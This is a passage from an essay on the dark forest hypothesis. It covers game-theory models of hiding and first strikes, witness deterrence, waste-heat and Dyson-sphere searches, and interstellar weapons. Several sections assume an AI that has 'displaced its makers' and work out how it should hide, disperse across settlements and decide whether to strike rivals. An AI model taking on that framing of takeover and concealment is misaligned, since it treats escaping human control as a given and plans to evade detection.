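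The reasoning model is closer to the novel. Civilizations appear at different times, start small and grow, and occasionally become five times as capable in a single step. Larger civilizations are easier to find, whether or not they hide. A stronger attacker is more likely to succeed against a weaker target. Each civilization starts out believing that almost nobody strikes, revises that belief by watching what happens to the others it has found, and then applies Ou's rules for hiding and striking.

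Here peaceful civilizations did start killing others, but they chose their targets by size. They struck 68 per cent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller, 60 per cent of those two to five times smaller, 1 per cent of those of similar size and none that were larger. New civilizations were broadcasting when they appeared, and a median of 13 per cent survived for 100 steps. Most of the others died before finding anyone.

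When success is almost certain and the reply almost harmless, little is left of the threshold except the cost of the strike. Ou set that cost at one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction, so a very faint suspicion was enough. Other settings gave very different results:

| Setting in the reasoning model | Median share of finds that a peaceful civilization struck |
|---|---|
| As described | 36% |
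| No hostile civilizations at all | 37% |
| No sudden leaps in capability | 18% |
| Beliefs fixed at the starting level | 14% |
| Strikes that others often see | 14% |
| Strikes a hundred times as costly | 1% |

Removing every hostile civilization made no real difference, which suggests that mostly benign intentions would offer little protection. But when growth was removed, leaving capabilities equal and fixed, no civilization struck first, 87 per cent of newcomers survived 100 steps, and about 160 civilizations were alive at a time, compared with about 20 before.

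Ou acknowledges choosing the settings and says the simulations illustrate the argument but are not evidence about the universe. The results depend most on the assumed cost of a strike, and nobody knows what a real interstellar weapon would cost. The models also leave out alliances and movement, so a civilization in them cannot keep a spare colony elsewhere.

### Noah Smith's objections

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, distinguishes fearing a genocidal civilization from becoming one. He thinks older stories in which everybody hides from a few killers make sense, and that Liu goes wrong by making killing the rational policy for everyone. Ou's game mostly supports him, since hiding is worthwhile under much weaker conditions than striking is. The selection model also supports him, but the reasoning model doesn't, at least when the finder is much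 stronger than what it finds and can strike using few resources.

Smith also asks who does the exterminating if every civilization is hiding. In the reasoning model, the same civilizations hide and kill. A median of only 10 per cent of established civilizations broadcast, yet the peaceful ones still struck about a third of what they found. Hiding and killing do conflict, since making strikes more visible cut the share struck from 36 to 14 per cent. But a civilization can do both if it is careful about whom it attacks.

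His other main objection is that space is transparent. The strongest civilizations could build large telescopes, look at every star and destroy whatever they found, so our survival suggests that nobody is doing this. This is a good argument against hunters that kill all life on sight, since Earth has had life for billions of years. It is weaker against hunters that wait for technology. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, so a hunter much more than fifty light-years away could not yet have detected our signals and hit us, even with a weapon that travels at the speed of light.

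Smith also doubts that the dark forest is a robust equilibrium, and on Ou's numbers it often isn't. With a base threat of 0.1 and a strike that takes few resources, restraint is stable if the strike's success rate is no higher than 90 per cent, and it is also the safer choice below 45 per cent.

### What a newly created AI should expect

An AI that has just displaced its makers would be a newcomer in Ou's sense, and probably small compared with anything that has been growing for a million years. Most of the simulated newcomers died because they broadcast until experience taught them not to. An AI that already knew the dark forest argument would have one advantage over them, because it could stop broadcasting on its first day, although it could not recall signals its makers had already sent.

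In the reasoning model, a larger civilization is easier to find, but peaceful civilizations almost never attack a peer and never attack anyone larger. Hostile ones attack whatever they find, though a weaker attacker is less likely to succeed. The most dangerous position is to be weak and visible. An AI could respond by staying tiny and silent, or by growing as fast as possible in the hope of matching a rival's size before anyone noticed, though it would have no way of knowing how large it needed to be.

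These results also change the numbers in the hiding rule. Suppose a tenth of the rivals that find an AI are hostile, the rest attack a much weaker target 68 per cent of the time, and attacks on weak targets nearly always succeed. The risk of extinction after detection is then about 71 per cent instead of 7 per cent. With the same chances of detection as before, an AI should stay silent unless openness is worth more than about 28, up from 2.8, so it surely should not talk to strangers.

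It doesn't settle whether the AI should expand. If one per cent of the galaxy's stars are at stake, and they count only if the AI survives to hold them, hiding is better only if extinction is at least as bad as losing about 2.3 billion home systems, or about 32 billion if the rivals that find it would be its equals.

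## How unseen witnesses change the decision to attack

*Dark Forest Theory* bases its threshold for striking on only two civilizations, so a successful strike ends the conflict. But other civilizations may see the strike, possibly including some the attacker doesn't know about. Having seen it destroy a neighbour without provocation, they may decide to destroy the attacker before it attacks them. This gives a potential attacker the same reason to avoid attention as its targets.

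### What an attacker has to get right

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to attacks between civilizations. "MAD" is mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if four conditions hold. It must identify everything the target could use to retaliate, hit all of it, and permanently end the target's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third civilization able and willing to attack it afterwards. The chance of punishment is one minus the product of these four probabilities. An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each condition still has about an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.815. At 90 per cent each, the chance is about 34 per cent.

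To judge whether that would deter anyone, Korhonen uses a standard from a study of American and Russian forces, which treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent. The ten largest American cities held about 7.9 per cent of the country's population. Korhonen concludes that an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything is probably enough. An 18.5 per cent chance of total destruction is well above that range. But if a civilization spread over many star systems expected punishment to destroy only a tenth of them, its expected loss would be under 2 per cent.

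Distance makes the first three conditions hard to meet. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. If an attacker detected a signal and sent a weapon at nearly the speed of light, the weapon would hit its target about 400 years after the signal was sent. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. In that time the target might have built habitats in the outer parts of its system or sent out colony ships.

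A few survivors could defeat the purpose of an attack meant to remove a future rival. A population of 5,000 growing by 1 per cent a year would return to seven billion after about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would require 2 per cent growth.) Either period is short on a galactic timescale, and the survivors would know that somebody had tried to kill them.

The fourth condition concerns witnesses. Korhonen suspects the most likely witnesses are relatives, such as colonies of the victim or the attacker. The victim's relatives would probably be in contact with it and could warn others. The attacker's relatives might turn on it too, partly because anyone seeking revenge might not distinguish them from the attacker.

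An attacker faces a problem whether its target is near or far. A distant target has centuries to grow before the weapon arrives. If targets are typically close, civilizations must be common, so there are probably many witnesses. This is the strongest part of Korhonen's case because it depends on the geometry of the galaxy rather than on alien psychology.

Korhonen also argues that a civilization nobody can ever harm gains no safety by killing a weak neighbour, while one that a neighbour could harm has to fear retaliation. This argument leaves out neighbours that are harmless now but may become dangerous in a thousand years. Civilizations in Ou's reasoning model killed this kind of neighbour most often. Such a neighbour can hardly retaliate, so only survivors and witnesses could deter the attack.

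### Adding witnesses to the threshold

Korhonen's formula gives the risk of attacking but not the risk of holding back, and a decision needs both. Ou's threshold has both, and it can be extended to include witnesses. Let *W* be the chance that an unseen third party notices the strike and destroys the attacker because of it. If the strike itself costs nothing, striking is better exactly when the chance *r* that the neighbour will attack satisfies

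*r* > {1 − [1 − (1 − *q*) × *q*] × (1 − *W*)} / *q*,

where *q* is still the chance that a strike succeeds. With *W* at zero, this reduces to the old threshold of 1 − *q*. The table again assumes that one neighbour in ten attacks whatever happens.

| Strike success *q* | Chance of punishment by a witness *W* | Threshold | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | Striking |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.41 | Striking |
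| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.58 | Restraint |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | Striking, the only stable outcome |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Striking, though restraint is also stable |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Restraint, by a hair |

A modest chance of punishment makes restraint the safer choice when weapons are fairly good, but the chance must be about even when weapons are nearly perfect.

*Dark Forest Theory* proves that an attacker does worse the more third parties might see the attack, and that if the target has enough allies, waiting is better than attacking whatever the target does. The paper also cites an argument that attacking on sight stops being a stable strategy if unseen civilizations can notice an attack more easily than they can find a hidden civilization.

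### Hiding without attacking

Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, keeps Liu's advice to hide, as a way to avoid unknown risks, but drops the advice to kill. In the passages Dam quotes, Yu reasons that an attacker cannot prevent more advanced civilizations from noticing, and that "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter". Yu also advises against observing a neighbour and recommends reducing all outside contact.

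A rule against attacking a neighbour in case unseen witnesses notice is safe only if those witnesses are more dangerous than the neighbour might become. If every civilization followed the rule, there would be no attackers to hide from, but nobody could confirm that, so each civilization would still have some reason to stay quiet.

In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that discovering a nearby civilization should be reassuring, because it implies many others that nobody has seen. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, a single civilization placed at random has about one chance in two million of being within 100 light-years of us, so anyone who found one that close should suspect that there were many more. If they have all survived so near one another, something probably keeps them from attacking. Jebari had earlier co-written *A Game of Stars*, which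 treated first contact as a trap in which each side may attack because it expects to be attacked. If both sides reason as the newer paper suggests, neither expects an attack, and so neither has that reason to strike first.

Jebari and Asker don't specify what has kept the others alive. Fear of witnesses or strong defences might also protect a newcomer, but if the others have survived only by hiding, a newcomer that shows itself gets no protection. The neighbour's survival may also be weak evidence of safety, because the neighbour could be young and not yet found. An AI that has looked and found nobody can't use the argument at all.

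### A list that is never complete

Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike first and found that ten of them assume a known set of players. In Dam's own model, no agent can know that it has identified all the others. An agent it has missed may be nearby, learn what it does and respond after a delay that depends on distance.

The model follows a survival-seeker, an agent that cares only about how long it remains able to act. It has located one other agent and can strike that agent, collaborate with it, or do neither. The model has a first step and *n* later steps, and the survival-seeker judges each option by the number of steps it expects to begin alive. Unseen agents matter because they can attack the survival-seeker, strike the agent it has located, or help it survive.

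Dam first proves that the agent can never know which course is best unless it has observed that every alternative would destroy it. This is true even if its neighbour is certain to attack, because an unseen agent might be about to kill that neighbour anyway. The unseen agent might then protect our agent if it had done nothing, but attack it if it had struck the neighbour.

The agent can still act on probabilities. Suppose one course would be better if no unseen agent did anything. Dam shows that it remains better, whatever else the agent believes, exactly when the agent gives a probability of at most

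*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

to an unseen agent acting. Here *m* is the number of extra steps the agent expects from the better course if nobody unseen acts, and *a* is its chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it.

The formula comes from weighing that gain against the worst case. No one attacks in the first step, so either course gives at least about 1 + *a* steps. In the worst case, the favoured course gives barely more than that. The other course gives nearly 1 + *a* + *a*(*n* − 1), because an unseen helper makes survival almost certain. The agent's maximum loss is therefore just under *a*(*n* − 1). If *w* is the probability that an unseen agent acts, the favoured course is sure to remain better only while (1 − *w*) × *m* is at least *w* × *a*(*n* − 1), which rearranges to the threshold.

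In Dam's main example, the neighbour attacks in every later step, and each attack has a 99% chance of killing the agent. The agent's strikes succeed 90% of the time, and *a* is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives 2.63 expected steps, compared with 1.91 for doing neither, so *m*, the difference, is 0.72.

| Later steps | Gain from striking *m* | Worst-case loss *a*(*n* − 1) | Threshold | Threshold if nobody unseen helps |
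|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over 200 steps, even a 4 per cent chance that somebody unseen will act puts the case for striking a known aggressor in doubt. But the last column shows that this result depends almost entirely on possible helpers. Without help, an agent with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each quiet step can't expect to last long, so the gain from striking levels off at about 7.3 steps. A helper that made survival nearly certain could add almost 180 steps. If help could raise the chance of surviving a step only to 95 per cent, the threshold would rise from 0.039 to about 0.30. An AI with no reason to expect a near-perfect protector should therefore give the lower threshold little weight.

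The threshold also depends on how far away unseen agents are. With six later steps, it is 0.398, but it rises to 0.525 if no unseen agent is close enough to respond before the third of these steps, and to 0.768 if none can respond before the fifth. Dam's agent can suppose that unseen agents are this far away but can never be certain of it.

None of this is advice to hold back. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course", and the threshold for doing neither is also below one half and falls towards zero over long periods. Above the threshold, the best course depends on what the agent thinks unseen agents would do. If it expects them to punish strikers, it may do better to wait. If it expects them to behave the same way whatever it does, it should still strike the known aggressor. Korhonen and Yu conclude against striking because they also assume that witnesses mostly respond to violence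 with violence.

### When a strike drives off a stronger enemy

Dam also describes a case in which being seen to strike makes the striker safer. Two unseen hostile agents are nearby. The strong one has already located our agent and has only one attack, which would kill a target 99 times in 100. The weak one kills only one time in ten and doesn't yet know where our agent is.

If our agent does nothing, the strong enemy attacks it. If our agent strikes its harmless neighbour, it reveals itself to the weak enemy, which attacks it first. This slightly lowers the strong enemy's chance of finding our agent alive. The value the strong enemy expects from attacking our agent falls from 0.891 to 0.803, below the 0.847 it expects from a target elsewhere, so it attacks that target instead. Our agent expects to begin 4.87 of the seven steps alive if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam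 calls this displacement because the strong enemy has nothing to fear from our agent and only switches to a better target.

The example works only in a narrow range, when the other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891. Above that range, the strong enemy would go to the other target whether or not our agent strikes. Below it, the strong enemy would attack our agent either way, and the strike would only add a second attacker. The strong enemy must also know what our agent did and how the weak one will respond. The example proves that witnesses don't always make striking more dangerous, but an AI could hardly rely on it as a plan.

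### Whether witnesses would punish anyone

A witness that attacks an aggressor also exposes itself. Korhonen accepts this but thinks the risk is easier to justify against an aggressor that has already shown it is willing to strike first and has revealed its weapons.

Each witness might still prefer to leave the attack to another, a situation game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Navarro and Pereau use it to model many civilizations that would all like somebody to destroy a newly discovered planet. Dam reports that the chance that at least one of them launches an attack approaches 1 − *c*/*v* as their number grows. In the standard form of the game, *c* is what a volunteer gives up and *v* is what each player gains if anyone volunteers.

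The same reasoning applies to punishing an attacker. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, the chance that at least one witness acts is 99 per cent with two witnesses and falls towards 90 per cent as the number of witnesses grows. If *c* is half of *v*, the chance falls from 75 per cent towards 50. An attacker has good reason to fear the first few witnesses, but a thousand may be no more dangerous than three, at least if they all know of one another and make the same calculation.

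Witnesses to an attack could also become more aggressive towards everybody. Tan's second preprint of September 2026, *When does a Dark Forest emerge?*, simulates a galaxy that civilizations enter and leave. According to Dam, each attack makes nearby observers more hostile, while attackers consider only retaliation from their target. Tan finds that a dark forest emerges only under some conditions. Tan built the observers' response into the model, so we can't learn from it whether real witnesses would punish the attacker or attack strangers.

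### More neighbours, more witnesses and more attackers

For an AI deciding whether to hide, each additional civilization is both a possible witness to an attack and a possible attacker. Witnesses make any one rival less likely to attack, which weakens the reason to hide, but having more possible attackers strengthens that reason.

Fear of witnesses can stop every peaceful civilization from attacking a newly created AI and still barely improve the AI's safety, because each additional rival might be hostile. Suppose the AI has a single rival and there are no witnesses. With the earlier figures, a rival that finds the AI has about a 71 per cent chance of destroying it, mostly because even peaceful civilizations tend to attack much weaker ones. Now suppose ten rivals find the AI, and fear of witnesses stops all the peaceful ones from attacking. If each rival still has a one in ten chance of being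 hostile, and hostile attacks nearly always succeed, the AI's risk of being destroyed is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. With twelve rivals it is 72 per cent, slightly higher than with a single rival and no witnesses.

The result would be different if witnesses also restrained hostile civilizations. Korhonen thinks that even irrationally aggressive ones can probably be deterred, and cites simulations of international relations in which aggressive states do worse in the long run than peaceful but vigilant ones that cooperate. But to bring the risk from ten rivals down to 7 per cent, each would need to have only about a 0.7 per cent chance of destroying the AI. It would be hard to deter rivals that reliably when some of them may not care whether they survive.

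A weak, noisy young AI does have one other protection, because a hunter that finds it has to consider that it may be bait. Korhonen points out that an advanced civilization might imitate a primitive one to lure hunters into revealing themselves. The AI doesn't have to do anything to get this protection, but a hunter that has watched the system for long enough might be able to rule out a trap.

An AI may also be safer if many civilizations know about it than if only one hunter does, because they are more likely to notice its destruction and work out who was responsible. A lone hunter may be able to kill the AI without anyone else learning that there was a victim. An AI that hides imperfectly could end up exposed to such a rival, with no witnesses to restrain the attacker.

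## What can be detected and what can be destroyed

The rules for hiding and striking assume values for two probabilities, the chance that others detect a civilization and the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Physics constrains both. An AI can switch off its radio transmitters, but it can't use energy without giving off heat. A hunter that notices the heat still has to get a weapon across light-years.

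### Why energy use ends as heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilizations that surround their stars with equipment to capture the light. In *Dyson Spheres*, Wright (2020) uses the term "Dyson sphere" for any large collection of artificial material around a star. Dyson pictured a swarm of separate objects, since a solid shell would drift and buckle. A swarm's main technosignature, or remotely observable sign of technology, is its waste heat.

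Wright (2023) sets out the energy budget in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. Unless the swarm is storing energy, the starlight coming in must equal the heat going out plus any energy that leaves in a more orderly form, such as a radio beam. Computing doesn't reduce the heat going out, because processors turn the power they use into heat. A machine can't convert all of its heat into a more orderly form, because starlight brings in entropy, a measure of disorder that can't be destroyed, and some of the energy has to leave as heat to carry that entropy away.

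For a shell of radius *R* that captures all of a star's light *L* and radiates from its outer surface,

*L* = 4π*R*² × σ*T*⁴,

where *T* is the shell's temperature and σ is a constant of nature. The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. At 1 AU, the distance from the Sun to the Earth, each square metre of shell must get rid of about 1,360 watts, which makes the shell 394 K, or about 120 °C. To cool it to 30 K, a builder would have to enlarge the radius to (394/30)², or about 172 AU, more than five times as far out as Neptune. The total power would still be 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts.

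Cooling a shell shifts its glow to longer wavelengths. The hot shell is brightest at about 7 micrometres and the cold one at about 97. At 22 micrometres, the longest wavelength that NASA's infrared survey satellite WISE could detect, the cold shell is some 23,000 times fainter than the hot one. That hides it from WISE, but a good telescope for longer wavelengths could still detect it.

A cold shell also takes a great deal of material. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 AU would use roughly the mass of the Earth. At 172 AU, a shell of the same thickness would have nearly 30,000 times the surface area and so need nearly 30,000 Earth masses, while all the Sun's planets together have about 450. Besides making the shell harder to detect, running cold would let it erase about 13 times as many bits of information as the shell at 1 AU with the same starlight, because the minimum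 energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. But Wright finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot sphere. An AI short of building material would therefore tend to be conspicuous in the mid-infrared, while one short of starlight might run cold even if it feared no rivals.

### Ways to be fainter

Using less power is the only lasting way to give off less heat. The distance at which a given telescope can detect a source grows with the square root of the source's power, so an AI that gives up 99 per cent of its power is detectable from only a tenth as far away. The number of stars within that distance falls by a factor of about 1,000, or closer to 100 if the distances are large compared with the thickness of the galaxy's disc.

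An AI could instead send its heat in directions where it thinks nobody is looking. To radiate into only a hundredth of the sky at the same temperature, it needs a hundred times the radiating surface, and anyone inside the beam sees it as a hundred times brighter. It also has to know where the observers are, which it can't know under the assumptions of the dark forest argument. Pointing the beam out of the galaxy's disc would avoid most stars, but stars directly above the AI and observers in other galaxies could still be in its path.

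Storing energy only delays the release of heat, and the stores soon become enormous. A year of sunlight has the energy content of about 130 trillion tonnes of matter, so even a perfect store would grow by that much each year. Meanwhile, the star would look too dim. Wright's review describes a proposal to search for stars that are dimmer at visible wavelengths than they should be for their type, which would detect a swarm that absorbed starlight and re-emitted none of the energy.

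A dormant AI gives off almost no heat beyond what any cold rock re-emits from starlight. But it can't think, repair itself or respond to danger unless part of it stays awake. If a neighbour's technology can leap ahead in a few centuries, as Liu supposes, staying dormant for long is itself risky.

### What galaxy surveys have found

A civilization that captured most of its galaxy's starlight would make the whole galaxy glow in the infrared. The best-known search for this glow is Ĝ, or G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). Its first result, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), was that civilizations using a whole galaxy's supply of starlight are very rare nearby.

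In the third Ĝ paper, Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 extended WISE sources. Their method could generally rule out only civilizations that captured more than 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight, because ordinary dust can produce a similar glow. They listed 93 candidate galaxies for closer study. In *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample*, Michael Garrett (2015) then compared the candidates' infrared and radio brightness. The two rise together in ordinary galaxies, but waste heat would add infrared without adding radio. He concluded that civilizations on this scale are very rare or absent.

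Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 galaxies by counting all of each galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat. The typical limit was between 1.7 and 2.9 per cent of the light of a galaxy like ours. They conclude that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could be giving off waste heat at 300 K equal to 21 per cent of the light of a galaxy like ours.

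That conclusion is too strong. The calculation includes only galaxies whose infrared light is already below the threshold, so it would exclude any galaxy that had that much waste heat. The published figure implies that nearly 1,000 of the 19,617 galaxies are above the threshold. Most presumably contain ordinary dust, but the method can't distinguish the dust's infrared light from waste heat.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, try to distinguish swarms from dust. A swarm dims visible starlight and adds infrared in proportion, and dust does something similar. But dust also reddens the light of glowing gas, which a swarm around individual stars need not do. They fitted a model of stars, dust, black holes and swarms to the brightness of 129 galaxies at 24 wavelengths, and tested the method by adding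 artificial swarms of known size to the data. In galaxies that have mostly stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the light.

All 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm. The results imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. For quiet galaxies without a dominant central black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight captured was 0.3 per cent. These limits apply to swarms warmer than about 100 K. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki that covered roughly three million galaxies and found none completely enclosed at temperatures just above the cosmic background. Both searches could miss a partly enclosed galaxy at 30 K.

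An AI could settle a great many stars without showing up in any of this. Huang and colleagues take the light of our galaxy as 30 billion Suns. On that figure, even the 0.3 per cent limit allows 90 million fully enclosed stars like the Sun. Red dwarfs, the most common kind of star, are much dimmer. If each gives off 3 per cent of the Sun's light, the limit allows three billion of them. The expander in the earlier example, which settled one per cent of the galaxy's stars, could stay under the limit by choosing red dwarfs. This would hide it only from observers in other galaxies with telescopes like ours. A rival a hundred light-years away could examine each star separately.

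### The Project Hephaistos candidates

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, individually examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. In 2024 it reported seven red dwarfs that gave off unexplained mid-infrared light. *Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) adds three weaker cases and finds that all ten are otherwise ordinary stars. If swarms produced the extra light, they would be capturing 6 to 17 per cent of the starlight at temperatures of about 100 to 275 K.

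Background galaxies now look like a more mundane explanation. WISE blurs together anything within several arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can appear to be part of it. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, traced a radio source near candidate G to an active black hole in a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other nine candidates in existing images. They found strong evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I appeared uncontaminated.

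Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star had a background galaxy about one arcsecond away that accounted for the infrared excess. D had passed every archival check and was still a false alarm, which leaves little hope for candidate I.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original search's estimate of false alarms was so low. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies close enough behind any one star is about 1.2 in 100,000. The original estimate multiplied this chance by the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected a star at those wavelengths only because a galaxy lies behind it. Multiplying by all five million stars instead gives about 60 cases, though Zackrisson and colleagues think this is too high because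 other checks would have removed many of them.

A hunter would face the same problem. If it had fired at the first seven candidates, it would have hit at least two ordinary, uninhabited red dwarfs, and probably more, and each shot would have risked exposing it. Better telescopes would help, as they did here, but a careful hunter would need time to use them.

### What Earth has already given away

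Life on Earth has been detectable from space for far longer than technology has existed here. Oxygen reacts readily with rock and other gases, so an atmosphere keeps a lot of it only if something keeps replacing it. On Earth, plants and microbes have done so for about two billion years. Oxygen absorbs certain wavelengths of the light that passes through the air, and light with this pattern has had time to cross our galaxy many thousands of times. Anyone in the Milky Way with a large enough telescope could therefore have known long ago that Earth probably had life.

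Earth's radio signals have travelled for only about a century. They have reached roughly one two-millionth of the galaxy's disc, and they weaken with the square of the distance. A few transmissions were much stronger than the rest. Andrews describes one of them, the message astronomers beamed from Arecibo towards the star cluster M13 in 1974, which will take more than 20,000 years to arrive. Shostak tells Andrews that nobody has ever given "the slightest thought" to turning off radars for safety.

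An AI that took over Earth could stop the radio at once, but it couldn't take back the oxygen signal. Even if it killed every plant, the gas would probably linger for a million years or more, and its decline would be a signal too. What such an AI can still conceal is that the planet now has technology. (That nobody has destroyed so visible a planet is evidence about hunters, but of a kind that needs separate treatment.)

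### The energy of a strike

A projectile moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light (0.9*c*) has a kinetic energy of about 1.29 times its mass times *c*², so each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 28 megatons of TNT. The table shows what heavier projectiles could do and how much energy an attacker would need, assuming that it wastes none. Humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, the figure Reiss and Feng (2025) use in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*.

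| Result | Energy in joules | Mass at 0.9*c* | Time at the Sun's full output | Time at humanity's power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 28-megaton explosion | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 kg | 0.3 nanoseconds | About 3 hours |
| An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 10²³ | About 860 tonnes | 0.3 milliseconds | About 300 years |
| Blowing the Earth apart | 2 × 10³² | About 1.7 trillion tonnes | 6 days | About 630 billion years |

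A patient attacker could devastate a planet's surface without becoming conspicuous. If it spread the launch of the 860-tonne projectile over a year, the average power would be about a hundred-billionth of the Sun's. But the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs left plenty of life behind, and an AI with equipment deep underground or on other moons might survive a similar impact. To be sure of destroying a whole planet, an attacker would need something like a star's power output, which would make it easy to see. Destroying a star, as a weapon does in *The Dark Forest*, would take far more energy. Scattering the Sun's matter would take as much as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years, unless the weapon could somehow release energy already inside the star.

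### Warning and aim

Light from the launch reaches the target before the projectile does. If the projectile travels *D* light-years at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, the target has *D* × (1/*β* − 1) years of warning. From 50 light-years away, that is about five and a half years at 0.9*c* and six months at 0.99*c*.

Reiss and Feng consider vessels so fast that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than outside. They calculate that a signal sent from such a vessel one light-year away would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the vessel itself. A launch 50 light-years away would therefore give about eight seconds of warning.

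The target gets this much warning only if it sees the launch, because a small, dark projectile would be very hard to spot on the way. The launch may be easier to see. Reiss and Feng doubt that rockets could reach the extreme speeds they consider, and think a beam, such as a laser, would have to push the vessel. An attacker might well use a beam to reach 0.9*c* too. It would point roughly at the target, and any light that missed the projectile would travel ahead of it.

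Aiming is also difficult. From 50 light-years away, the Earth appears about five millionths of an arcsecond across. The attacker sees it where it was 50 years ago and must hit it where it will be in another 55 years or so. Since the Earth moves its own diameter every seven minutes, the attacker has to predict its orbit to within minutes over more than a century. If the projectile can steer, the prediction can be much less precise. One light-year from the target, a sideways push of about 4 kilometres per second would shift the point of arrival by 1 AU.

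A target in open space can be hard to hit if it moves unpredictably. If a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, it will be about 1.6 million kilometres from its expected position after 50 years. An unguided shot would miss, and a guided one would have to find the habitat again as it approached.

High speed also endangers the projectile. In Reiss and Feng's paper, an enemy destroys fast vessels by leaving objects in their path. At the vessels' extreme speed, hitting a stationary 100-kilogram object would release about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A vessel limited to an acceleration that humans can bear could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, as measured from outside. Reiss and Feng argue that this vulnerability gives such travellers a strong reason to hide, especially since 10,000 years of a planet's history would pass in one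 year of their own. A slower civilization has much less to fear from this, so the argument supports the dark forest only if civilizations choose to live at such speeds.

For the same reason, a planet could defend itself with gravel. A projectile moving at 0.9*c* releases about 28 kilotons of energy when it hits one gram of material. But the fragments keep most of their forward speed, so the defender has to break up the projectile far from home. Fragments pushed sideways at 10 kilometres per second take more than ten minutes to clear the Earth, and they travel more than 1 AU in that time. The defender also has to put the gravel in the projectile's path, which is hard with so little warning.

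### Attackers that copy themselves

A hunter could avoid most of these problems by sending a machine that builds more machines when it arrives, like Saberhagen's Berserkers. It can travel slowly, look for its target and hunt down survivors. If each machine makes one copy of itself a year, one machine becomes more than a trillion within 40 years. Copying may be faster than that. Reiss and Feng mention photosynthesizing bacteria that can double within hours.

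But when the first machine arrives, it is alone in a system where the defender may control most of the energy. The defender needs to destroy it before it has made many copies, and the heat from its growing industry could reveal it. The hunter also loses control of its machine, which may take thousands of years to arrive and then receives each order years after it was sent. A defender that captures a machine may learn who sent it. The hunter also has to be fairly confident that the machine's copies will never turn against their maker.

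### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Liu's plot assumes that attack is easy, as do some of the models described earlier, in which the stronger side never fails. That is plausible when the target is a civilization confined to one planet. The planet follows a predictable path and can't dodge, the attacker can choose when to fire and can fire repeatedly, and energy is hardly an obstacle.

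Jebari suggests to Andrews that we may have survived because it is "really difficult" to attack over interstellar distances. Korhonen's point about delays supports this, since a distant target has centuries to spread out before the attack arrives.

The two sides are mostly imagining different targets. A biological species that needs one planet's air and water can be wiped out by an attack on that planet. An AI can run on many kinds of equipment in many places, and can copy itself to new places far more easily than people can move. An established AI therefore looks considerably harder to destroy than the civilization that built it, although a new AI with all its hardware on one planet is about as exposed as its makers.

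If an AI has *N* settlements and an attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ᴺ. The table assumes that the attacker destroys 95 per cent of the settlements it aims at. In the middle column, the attacker has only an 80 per cent chance of finding each settlement, so *p* falls to 0.76. In the last column, it finds them all, and there is also a 10 per cent chance that one shared weakness destroys them all.

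| Settlements | All found | 80% found | All found, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | 36% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99.99% | 83% |
| 100 | 99.4% | Over 99.99% | 89% |

Having many settlements can make up for very poor defences, and a little concealment helps a lot because the attacker has to find every one. With ten settlements, a one-in-five chance of missing each raises the chance that at least one survives from 40 to 94 per cent.

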